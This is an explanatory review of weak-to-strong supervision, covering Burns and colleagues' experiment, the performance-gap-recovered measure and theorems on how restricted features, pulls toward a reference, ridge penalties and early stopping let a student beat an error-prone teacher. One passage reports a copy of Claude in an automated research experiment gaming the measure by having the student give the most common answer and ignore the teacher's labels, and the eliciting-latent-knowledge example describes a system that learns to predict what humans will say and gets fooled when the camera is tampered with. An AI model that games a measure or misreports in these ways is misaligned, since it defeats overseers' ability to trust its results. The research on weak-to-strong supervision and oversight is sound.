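# Do inductive biases and regularisation toward a reference help a strong model learn from a weak supervisor?

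## What is weak-to-strong supervision, and why would a student not simply copy its teacher?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable teacher. The teacher can be a smaller model or a person, and some of its labels are wrong. The student may reproduce the teacher's mistakes, or it may learn the task the teacher was attempting and do it better than the teacher can. Researchers call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalisation.

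Researchers are interested in weak-to-strong supervision because developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, and training strengthens the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether such code is safe to run or does what the user asked, so human labels on it would be weak labels. The team could not test this case directly, so it used a small language model in place of the human reviewers and a large one in place of a superhuman model.

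### The experiment and its measure

Burns and colleagues started from pretrained models in the GPT-4 family, which had so far only learned to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. For each task, they did three training runs. First, they fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, meaning that they trained it further on that one task. The teacher's predictions on examples it had not seen became the weak labels. Second, they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the weak labels alone. Third, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger pretrained model on correct labels. The score of this last model is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with good supervision.

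For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. They trained the teacher on one half of each dataset and had it label the other, keeping questions about the same passage in the same half. The teacher's labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes". For chess, a model had to name the best first move in a puzzle. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000 that the teacher had labelled.

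To compare results across tasks, the paper introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. A student at the teacher's level scores 0, one at the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. The ratio doesn't show how large the gap between teacher and ceiling is. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a student at 89% also scores 0.5. Computing PGR also requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to mark all three models, so researchers can measure it only on tasks with known answers.

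In the 2023 baseline, which used no special method to discourage copying, students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. The share recovered (PGR) rose as either model grew, and the median was nearer a quarter for the smallest teacher and the largest student. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could pass 40% with teachers only a little weaker than the student, but for any given teacher it fell as students grew. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

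These figures are now out of date. In the experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. One copy ignored the teacher and had the student give whichever answer came up most often, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified that entry, but it shows that a high PGR does not prove that the student learned anything from the teacher's labels.

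### Why copying is the expected result

It is surprising that students beat their teachers at all, because the training objective rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including the wrong ones. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the paper, says that one might naively expect the strong model to imitate all of the teacher's errors.

A student with unlimited examples, enough capacity to represent the teacher's behaviour, and training that fits the weak labels perfectly will agree with the teacher on every question, so its PGR is zero. To do better, the student must disagree with the teacher on at least as large a share of the questions as the gap between their accuracies. In the example above, a student at 75% with a teacher at 60% must contradict the teacher on at least 15% of the questions, and a student that reaches the ceiling must do so on at least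 30%. Any gain therefore has to come from something that stops the student from fitting the weak labels perfectly.

More data does not help here because a trained teacher's mistakes are systematic, meaning they depend on the input. The teacher may, for instance, misread every sentence with a double negative, and each further example makes that pattern easier for the student to learn. If the teacher instead flipped one answer in five at random, its errors would have no pattern, and a student with enough examples could average them away.

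In practice, students copy some of their teachers' errors and correct others. Burns and colleagues found that students trained on the plain objective often agreed with their teachers at a higher rate than the teachers were right, which can only happen if the students copied some of the errors. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

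A limited supply of training data is one thing that can keep a student from copying its teacher perfectly. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students on the output probabilities of teachers, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Some students outperformed their teachers, but only when trained on a limited amount of text. With enough text, they only matched them. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved a version of this result for linear regression. Their teacher and student have the same capacity and follow the same training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping (ending training before the student fits its labels as closely as it can). The student can still outperform the teacher, provided it has enough weak labels to learn enough of the task but not so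 many that it inherits the teacher's noise.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

When a student does not copy its teacher, what it learns depends on something besides the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so sorting by shape and sorting by location both fit every label. The network learned to sort by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, could not have learned to sort by location.

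Both networks had the same labels, so the difference lies in their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. More than one function fits any finite training set. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the training material among the things that determine which one a network learns. An inductive bias can also favour the wrong rule, as the standard network's did.

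A bias can forbid a solution or merely make it expensive. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, prefers the milder sort and illustrates it with curve fitting. One can restrict a curve to low powers of x. Or one can allow powers up to the fifteenth and add a penalty on each coefficient w that grows with its power j:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1

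If the points lie on a straight line, the penalty favours a straight line, and the curve uses higher powers only when it needs them to fit the data. In Wilson's tests, the penalised curve matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-power curve, whatever the amount of data. A penalty or limit like this, which favours some solutions over a closer fit to the labels, is called regularisation.

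Wilson's penalty pulls every coefficient toward zero, which is a poor target for a network that has already learned something. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) replaced the usual penalty on a network's weights w, (α/2)‖w‖², with (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖², where w⁰ is the weights after pretraining and α sets the strength of the pull. The pretrained model is the reference solution toward which regularisation pulls the student. On image classification, all the penalties they tried with this reference did better than the usual one. Their labels were scarce but correct, so the result supports preserving what a network learned in pretraining but leaves open whether the same pull helps a student avoid its teacher's errors.

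The stars and moons can show what would have to happen. Suppose a teacher labels 100 pictures by location, and five of them show a star in a moon's corner, so the teacher calls those five stars moons. The location rule fits all 100 labels and the shape rule fits only 95, so training on fit alone will choose location. Now suppose there is a reference model that already sorts by shape, and the penalty for moving from it to the location rule equals eight wrong labels. Adding wrong labels and penalty gives a total of 5 for the shape rule and 8 for the location rule, so the student keeps to shape. With twelve misplaced stars the totals are 12 and 8, and the student copies the teacher. The same penalty applies even if the labeller did care about location, and with five misplaced stars it would then keep the student from learning the right rule.

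The word prior covers all such preferences that a learner brings to its labels. Three kinds might help a student with a weak teacher:

- **Restricting the student.** A developer can freeze a language model's internals and train only a single linear layer on top. The student then cannot fit any error that this one layer is unable to express.
- **Pulling it toward a reference.** A developer can fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions and charge it for every departure from the answers it gave before. With language models the charge is often the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In a related method, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions.
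- **Pretraining on related material.** A model that has read a great many product reviews may already separate praise from complaint, so that even error-prone labels are enough to tell it which of the two to call "positive". Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of half-finished versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, and found that students began to beat their teachers only after enough pretraining.

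### From small models to people

In the analogy, the small teacher stands for people, and the student stands for a system more capable than they are. Such a system could also learn either of two rules. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether it is safe. The system could translate its own internal picture of the room into words, or it could predict what a human observer would say after watching the camera footage. Both rules fit the training data equally well as long as the human labellers are right, but they give different answers when someone tampers with the camera. Once the labellers make a mistake, the data favour predicting the human's answer, because that reproduces the mistake.

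Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the problem it stands for, and the first is how easily the student can imitate its teacher. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing, so imitating a human teacher may be easy for them. The students in the 2023 experiment had no comparable training in predicting small language models, and the larger students copied their teachers' errors less than the smaller ones did. The experiment's results may therefore look better than what human supervisors would get.

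The other difference is that the pretraining data already contains human-level answers. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data very likely included simple science questions much like those in one of the test sets, and their chess data came from players rated 1800 or higher. A weak teacher may have had to do little more than point to something the student had already seen done well. If a system's abilities exceed those of people, its training text may contain no such examples, and those abilities could be harder to draw out. To check whether the effect depends on such examples, the team had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a network that had learned from images without labels. The student still did significantly better than AlexNet, so the effect does not depend on having seen the answers in pretraining, at least for recognising objects in photographs, a task where people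 can check the answers.

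## When does limiting what the student can represent guarantee that it beats its teacher?

A limit that keeps a student from representing its teacher's mistakes may also keep it from representing the right answer. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which the limit can only help.

### The projection theorem

Their student is a pretrained network with frozen internals that turns each input into a list of numbers, called features. Training fits only a head, a simple function of these features. The task is to predict a number, such as a molecule's solubility, and a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct values. With unlimited labels from the weak teacher, training finds the head whose predictions are closest to those labels. The average squared difference that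 remains between the student's and teacher's predictions is called the misfit.

The theorem places two conditions on the set of functions the student can reach:

- **The set contains the truth.** Some head on the student's features gives the correct value for every input.
- **The set is convex.** If the student can reach two functions, it can also reach every weighted average of them. The set of all linear heads has this property.

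Under these conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, whose errors may be as systematic as they like.

The proof is geometric. Treat every function as a point, and let the squared distance between two points be the average squared difference between their predictions. Call the truth T, the teacher W and the student S. Training makes S the reachable point closest to W. Now consider the angle at S in the triangle TSW. If it were less than 90 degrees, a small step from S toward T would bring the student closer to W. Convexity makes every point between S and T reachable, so the student could take that step, and S would not have been the closest point after all. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees. In such a triangle, the square of the side opposite the angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two:

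|TW|² ≥ |TS|² + |SW|²

The left side is the teacher's error, and the right side is the student's error plus the misfit.

Suppose there are two questions and the correct answer to both is 0, so the truth is (0,0). For simplicity, let error be the sum of the squared differences from the correct answers. The teacher answers (1,1), so its error is 2. The student can give any answer to the first question but always answers 0 to the second, so the closest it can get to the teacher is (1,0). Its error is then 1, the misfit is 1, and the theorem holds with equality. The student drops the teacher's mistake on the second question but fully copies its mistake on the first.

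If the teacher's answer is (1,0) instead, the student can match it exactly, so the misfit is 0 and the student's error is the same as the teacher's. The limit on the student is the same as before, but the teacher's whole error now lies in the direction the student can express.

### When the conditions fail

Suppose the correct answers are (0,1) and the teacher again answers (1,1). The teacher is now right about the second question, but the student still cannot give that answer.

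| Correct answers | Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The teacher's labels, the student's answers and the misfit of 1 are the same in the first and last rows. The student gains a point in the first row because it discarded an error, and loses a point in the last because it discarded correct information.

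Convexity matters too. Let the truth be (0,0) again and the teacher (1,1), but suppose the student can reach only two points, (0,0) and (2,1). The student picks (2,1) because it is closer to the teacher, and ends with an error of 5 even though it could have reached the truth. If it could also reach the points on the line segment between those two, it would pick (1.2, 0.6), with an error of 1.8.

Charikar and colleagues proved a second version of the bound for a student that can only get within a distance ε of the truth and sees a limited number of weak labels. This version has extra terms, one of which grows with the square root of ε, and they can cancel the guaranteed gain. In their simulations, the gain still almost exactly equalled the misfit, even though the student could not represent the truth perfectly. This also held when they made the set of functions non-convex by adding a nonlinear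 step after the head.

With the roles reversed, so that an 8-layer network taught a 2-layer one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened with the original roles when both networks had little pretraining data. The 8-layer student had learned worse features than its 2-layer teacher, and it performed worse. In this theory, the strong model is the one with the better features, which need not be the larger one.

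Most of the tasks in the 2023 OpenAI experiment were classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to this loss in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025). The functions that a linear head with probability outputs can represent do not form a convex set, so they let the student average the outputs of k heads, which leaves an error term that shrinks like 1/√k. Their result also requires a reversed form of the usual training loss, discussed in a later section.

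Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with 100 heads on four text datasets, using GPT-2 models as teacher and students. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. The main reason was that the students could not represent the tasks exactly, since even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured teacher and student against the best student they could train on correct labels, instead of against the labels themselves, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

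### Students that must treat similar inputs alike

The projection theorem depends on which functions the student can represent. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked instead at how a student treats neighbouring inputs, such as two paraphrases of one film review. Suppose a positive review has ten paraphrases and the teacher labels two of them negative. A student that must give all ten the same label fits the teacher's labels best by calling them all positive, which corrects the two mistakes. If the teacher mislabels six of the ten, the best fit under the same constraint is to call them all negative, so the student gets every one wrong.

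The theorem considers each true class separately, such as all the positive reviews, and requires the teacher to mislabel less than half of it. Its two main conditions are robustness and expansion. Robustness means that, for most inputs, the student gives the input and its neighbours the same label. Expansion requires the teacher's mistakes to be mixed in among its correct labels. For any large enough group of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, the share of mislabelled examples that are neighbours of the group must be more than c times the group's share of the correctly labelled examples. If c is 0.8 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples include more than 72% of the mislabelled ones, and a robust student gets those right as well.

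Let α be the teacher's error rate in the class, d the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and r the share on which the student is not robust. Provided that d and r are not too large, the theorem gives

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αr/(1 − 2α)

For a fully robust student, r is 0, and the bound falls below the teacher's error rate only if d is less than 1.5cα. So the student has to follow the weak labels fairly closely. In the projection theorem, more disagreement meant more gain because the student could only move toward the truth. Here a disagreement may also be a new mistake, so more disagreement raises the bound on the student's error.

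Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher, which labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it was the other way round. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into features. The results, each the worst of five training runs, differed by class:

- **Negative reviews.** The teacher was wrong on 11% and the measured c was 0.85, so d had to stay below about 14%. It was 12%, and the student's error was 4%.
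- **Positive reviews.** The teacher was wrong on 33% and c was 0.50, which puts the limit at about 25%. The student disagreed with the teacher on 29%, and its error was 35%, slightly worse than the teacher's.

The limit on d predicts both outcomes, but it doesn't help much in choosing a student in advance, because measuring expansion requires correct labels to identify the teacher's mistakes.

Whether a student beats its teacher depends on the student's features as much as on the data. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words can reproduce the teacher perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. This student is a far simpler model than SentenceBERT, but it can easily express the teacher's rule.

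### Features the teacher and student do not share

A teacher fits some of the noise in its training labels, which causes systematic errors in its predictions. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a student whose features differ from the teacher's can average out much of this error. In their example, the task is to identify a car's brand from a photograph. A teacher that uses the car's design makes errors that depend on the design, but those errors look almost random to a student that uses the logo.

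Their analysis treats fine-tuning as linear regression on pretrained features. The teacher's features span d_w dimensions and the student's d_s, and d_o measures how many they share. The teacher trains on n labels with noise of variance σ², then labels N examples for the student. The parts of their errors due to noise are:

teacher: σ² d_w / n

student: σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)]

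The first term in the brackets is the noise in the shared features. The student inherits all of it, no matter how many weak labels it gets. The second term is the noise in features that only the teacher has, and it shrinks as N grows.

In the simulations, the teacher had 200 dimensions and the student had 100. With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 weak labels, the bracket is 10 + 0.1 × 190 = 29. The teacher's corresponding value is 200 when n is large, so about 15% of the noise remains. With 90 shared dimensions, the bracket is 101 and about half the noise remains. The student could beat its teacher in both cases, but with 90 shared dimensions, training the student directly on the n noisy labels would have worked better than using the teacher.

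Real pretrained models followed a similar pattern. The team had five image classifiers teach CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, to estimate people's ages from photographs. CLIP tended to reach a higher PGR when it shared a smaller part of the teacher's features.

This account assumes that both models can represent the task almost exactly, so the formula doesn't apply to a teacher whose features leave out something the task requires. It also assumes that noise causes most of the error. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise until this was no longer true, the student could fail to beat its teacher.

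### A student that can copy but does not

In all of these results, something keeps the student from reproducing the teacher exactly. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that a student can succeed without any such obstacle. Their student can represent the teacher perfectly and fits every weak label. The teacher is barely better than guessing, but with enough weak labels the student's accuracy on new examples approaches 100%.

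This works because the student has more features than weak labels, so many solutions fit the labels exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. Wu and Sahai assume Gaussian features in which the direction that determines the true label stands out more for the student than for the teacher. The smallest-weight solution relies mostly on that direction. It also fits the wrong labels, but it does so with small weights spread over the many remaining features, which have little effect on new predictions (benign overfitting).

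The result depends on the number of weak labels. With too few, the student does no better than guessing. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher once the weak labels outnumber the features. Experiments with a small nonlinear network in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) showed a similar sequence. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted them perfectly and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy. With 2,000, it fitted them and did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it improved early in training and then got worse, so early stopping would have helped.

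### Dropping both conditions

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, needed neither a convex set of functions nor a truth the student can reach. Their result covers the Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. It has a familiar form:

average student error ≤ average teacher error − average misfit + residual

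In exchange, they accepted an inequality that holds only on average over the randomness in training, so it guarantees nothing about any particular teacher and student. The inequality also has a residual term, which may be larger than the misfit. This term is zero when the student's predictions equal those of the "posterior mean" teacher, the average of all the teachers that could have produced this student. In general nobody can compute this average, but training several teachers and combining their labels approximates it. When Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and Qwen models, the students' loss fell.

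The same paper works through a case in which the residual disappears. The student is a wide network with fixed random features and a ridge penalty on its head, and it has fewer weak labels than input dimensions. As the network becomes much wider than the teacher, the residual goes to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the teachers' weights and γ is the number of weak labels divided by the number of input dimensions. With half as many labels as dimensions, the average gain is B/2. This gain comes entirely from differences between teachers. A student that matched the average teacher would still inherit any mistake that every teacher made.

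*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a related negative result. It models a setting where the student's starting point and the weak labels are both biased. Training the student on those labels does not lead it to the correct function, even with unlimited data, and a mixture of the two sources generally does not either.

### Can misfit predict the gain without correct labels?

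Anyone can measure misfit, since it only compares the student with the teacher. If it reliably equalled the gain, developers could tell how much a student had improved on tasks where nobody knows the right answers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed why it cannot do this alone. Their results cover squared error and linear students, including a linear head on fixed features. For a student that projects the teacher's labels onto what it can represent, as in the first theorem, the gain is exactly

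gain = misfit − 2 × overlap

Here the overlap is the average product of the correct answer and the part of the weak label that the student discarded. If the student can represent the correct answers, the overlap is zero and the gain equals the misfit. In the last row of the table above, where sums replace averages, the student discarded (0,1) and the correct answers were (0,1), so the overlap is 1 and the gain is 1 − 2 = −1.

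Li and Cai showed that no better use of the same data can avoid this problem. They constructed two situations with identical inputs, teachers and trained students, but different correct answers. The student does worse than its teacher by 1 in one situation and better by 3 in the other. A method without correct labels can't distinguish the two situations, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student beats its teacher.

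Without labels, we can still bound the student's gain over its teacher if we assume that the student's error would be at most A if it were trained on correct labels. Li and Cai's analysis then implies that the gain is at least misfit − 2√(A × misfit), which is positive whenever the misfit is more than four times A. For example, a student that would reach an error of 0.1 with correct labels has beaten its teacher if the misfit is above 0.4. But nobody can check A on a task with no known answers.

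In simple cases, a modest number of correct labels would be enough to tell whether the student has improved on its teacher. In Li and Cai's simulations, this took about 100 labels, with a 10% chance of error. Judging 256 unrelated teachers at once took about 750. The labels have to come from the kinds of input that matter, because a random sample may miss rare ones.

To choose among teachers, Charikar and colleagues suggest training a student on each teacher's labels and keeping the student with the smallest value of teacher error minus misfit. This picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets. Calculating the teacher's error requires correct labels, but the metric in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) does not. It measures how much of what the student can represent lies outside what the teacher can represent, which is information the weak labels cannot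 carry. The noise that Dong and colleagues' student averages away is instead in features that only the teacher has.

The metric correlated strongly with student performance in three sets of experiments. In one of them, 28 smaller language models each taught Qwen-7B, and training updated all of the student's weights. The metric can therefore help in choosing a teacher for a given student, but determining whether the student has beaten that teacher also requires knowing the teacher's error.

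## When does shrinkage or early stopping filter out a teacher's errors?

In the projection theorem, a student either can or cannot express a given error of its teacher's. Two common training choices limit what the student learns without changing which functions it can express. A penalty on large weights discourages functions that need them, and early stopping ends training before the student has learned the slower functions. The student therefore drops the teacher's errors that need large weights or long training, but it also loses any part of the truth that needs them.

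### Ridge regression as a filter

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

loss = average of (student − teacher)² + λ‖w‖²

Here w stands for the student's weights, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward zero. The pull is stronger on some features than on others. Consider a student that turns film reviews into features. Reviews vary a great deal in overall tone, but few are sarcastic, so a feature for tone has a high variance and a feature for sarcasm a low one. With uncorrelated features and unlimited weak labels, the penalty acts on each feature separately. If the teacher gives weight a to a feature with variance v, the student picks the weight b that minimises v(b − a)² + λb², which is

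b = a × v/(v + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the student keeps 91% of the teacher's weight on a feature with variance 1 and 9% of its weight on a feature with variance 0.01. A low-variance feature needs a large weight to affect the predictions much, and the penalty is higher for large weights. The same formula holds for correlated features if v is the variance along a direction, meaning a combination of features that varies independently of the other combinations.

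Suppose the truth depends only on a direction of variance 1, and its average squared size is 1. The teacher gets this part right but adds noise of total squared size 1 in directions of variance 0.01, so its error is 1. At λ = 0.1, the student loses 9% of the signal and keeps 9% of the noise. Each adds 0.0909² ≈ 0.0083 to the student's error, for a total of about 0.017.

If the truth instead lies in a direction of variance 0.01 and the teacher has it exactly right, the student again keeps only 9% of the teacher's signal there. Its error is 0.909² ≈ 0.83, while the teacher's is 0. In the film example, the student mostly ignores sarcasm even though the teacher understood it.

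| Penalty λ | Student's error: true signal at variance 1, noise at 0.01 | Student's error: true signal at variance 0.01, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (copies the teacher) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

Early stopping has a similar effect. If a linear student starts from zero and follows the gradient in very small steps, then after time t it has learned the fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of the teacher's weight in a direction of variance v. At t = 10, it has learned almost all of the signal in the first case and 9.5% of the noise, so its error is about 0.009. At t = 1,000, it has also learned nearly all the noise, and its error is back near 1.

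The amount of data can also set the stopping point. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear students that use each weak label once. Such a student learns the directions whose variance exceeds a threshold and barely moves in the rest. The threshold falls as the number of labels grows.

### Correcting a teacher that fitted too much noise

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in its first case that shrinkage can help even when every input direction has the same variance. Both models use ridge regression. The teacher learns from n true labels with added noise, in d dimensions, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on new inputs. If the teacher's penalty is too small, it fits some of the noise and its weights become too large overall, so the student can improve on the teacher by shrinking them.

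The best penalty for the teacher is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in its labels. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student can never outperform the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is lower and the student has more weak labels than dimensions, the student outperforms the teacher with any sufficiently small penalty of its own.

For example, with four labels per dimension, a noise variance of 1 and true weights whose squares sum to 1, the teacher's best penalty is 0.25. Moniri and Hassani's formulas give an error of 0.333 for a teacher trained with no penalty, not counting the label noise that no model could predict. A student with unlimited weak labels does better at any penalty between 0 and 1, and its error falls to 0.25 at the best penalty, 1/3. A teacher with the right penalty would have reached 0.236, so the student recovers most of the accuracy the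 teacher lost through poor tuning.

When there are fewer weak labels than dimensions, the student loses some of the teacher's information even without a penalty. The student then outperforms the teacher only if the teacher's penalty was far enough below the best value and the student's own penalty lies between a lower and an upper limit.

This mechanism can't improve on a well-tuned teacher, but Moniri and Hassani describe two others that can help a student with useful pretraining:

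- **A penalty that suits the task.** The student's penalty is much weaker along one direction, which it learned in pretraining. The closer this direction is to the true one, the more the student gains, and with a close enough match it can beat even a teacher with the best possible ridge penalty. In simulations with such a teacher, students with a poor match never won, whatever their penalty.
- **Skills the teacher lacks.** The task combines an easy component with a hard one. Moniri and Hassani compare them to the vocabulary of a new language and the ability to reason. The teacher learns only the easy component, while the student already has the hard one from pretraining. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights line up with both. Too much training on those labels could make it forget the hard component, so this mechanism also depends on stopping in time. The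 theorem is about what the weights pick up and doesn't bound the student's error.

### Correcting a teacher that is too small

A teacher can also make mistakes because it is too small for the task, even with perfect data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The teacher has few units and fits the true function as well as those units allow. The student has many more units and learns from the teacher's predictions with early stopping.

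Let the true function have an average squared size of 1, and call the teacher's error E. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can fall to about E^1.49 for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and to about E² for linear networks. If E is 0.01, these come to roughly 0.001 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. They also proved that the student's error is always at least ¾E².

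The limit is a square because the teacher's predictions are the closest its units can get to the truth, which makes its error perpendicular to its predictions. A teacher with an error of 0.01 therefore reproduces the true function at 99% of its proper size. The missing 1% accounts for 0.01² = 0.0001 of the error, and the other 0.0099 consists of false patterns that the teacher added. Early stopping can remove the false patterns, but it can't restore the missing 1% because it only shrinks what the teacher supplies. A student pulled toward a pretrained model instead of toward zero might get the missing part from that model, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

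Oliveira and Paquette (2026) report in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that ReLU students can also reach an error that scales as the square of the teacher's. Their result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones and covers targets made of patterns of a single degree, such as purely quadratic ones. As training goes on, the student learns more of the true function, which lowers one part of its error, but also more of the teacher's false patterns, which raises another. With unlimited training time, it becomes identical to the teacher.

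A student can often finish learning a quadratic target long before it picks up the teacher's higher-degree errors, which leaves plenty of time to stop training. With 100 input dimensions, for example, a degree-four pattern takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as a quadratic one. Stopping at the right time is harder when the target mixes degrees, because by the time the student has learned the slower, higher-degree part well, it may have absorbed errors that an earlier stop would have avoided. Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which no single stopping time achieves the full quadratic gain.

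### Improving faster as data grows

More training data usually lowers a model's error at a predictable rate, and a student can have a better rate than its teacher. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, studied random-feature models in which both teacher and student have a ridge penalty. They assumed that the variance of the k-th direction falls as k^(−α) and that the true function's coefficients also fall as a power of k, with a larger r meaning a faster fall. With the best settings, the error of either model shrinks in proportion to

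n^(−2αs/(1 + 2αs))

where n is the number of correct labels the teacher had and s is the smaller of r and 1. A student therefore can't improve on the rate of a perfectly tuned teacher.

A student can improve greatly on a badly tuned teacher. If α is 2 and r is ½, the best possible rate is n^(−2/3), so 1,000 times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 100. A teacher with far too small a penalty and plenty of features may not improve as n grows, because it fits the noise in every new label. A student trained on that teacher's predictions can still reach n^(−2/3) if its own penalty is suitable and the number of weak labels grows at least as fast as n. The teacher's predictions still contain the true signal, and the student's penalty removes enough of the noise to recover it.

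When noise causes most of the teacher's error, as it does here, the right settings always give the student a better rate. When the teacher has instead lost too much of the signal, they do so only sometimes. In both cases the student, though the stronger model, must be regularised enough that it effectively fits fewer directions than the teacher.

Wu and colleagues derived these rates from formulas that approximate the students' errors, and the formulas closely matched experiments on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits.

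Anyone who controls such a teacher's training could fix the problem by training it with a larger regularisation penalty. This isn't possible when the teacher is a person, so any correction has to happen in the student.

### When the student learns its own features

The students in these theorems have fixed features, apart from the one in Moniri and Hassani's last mechanism. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* learns its features during training. Each input consists of three patches, two with signals that indicate the correct label and one with noise. Signals are either easy or hard. A hard signal can appear in either of two opposite forms, and the linear teacher's outputs for them are also opposite, so its accuracy is no better than chance when an input has no easy signal. The student, a small convolutional network with ReLU units, can use separate filters for the two forms, so it has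 the capacity to classify every input correctly.

What the student learns depends on how often easy and hard signals occur together. Suppose 40% of inputs have only easy signals, 50% have both and 10% have only hard ones. The teacher gets half of the hard-only inputs wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. On inputs with both signals, the teacher uses the easy signal to choose the right label, and the student can learn the hard signal from that label. On hard-only inputs, the teacher's right and wrong labels roughly cancel out. If inputs with both signals were rare, the student would have few useful examples of the hard signal.

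With abundant data, the student provably reaches almost zero error on new inputs while it still disagrees with a noticeable share of the weak labels, which would be about 5% in the example. The proof doesn't cover the later stage of the experiments, when overtraining raised the student's error back to about the teacher's level.

### Scarce labels act like a penalty

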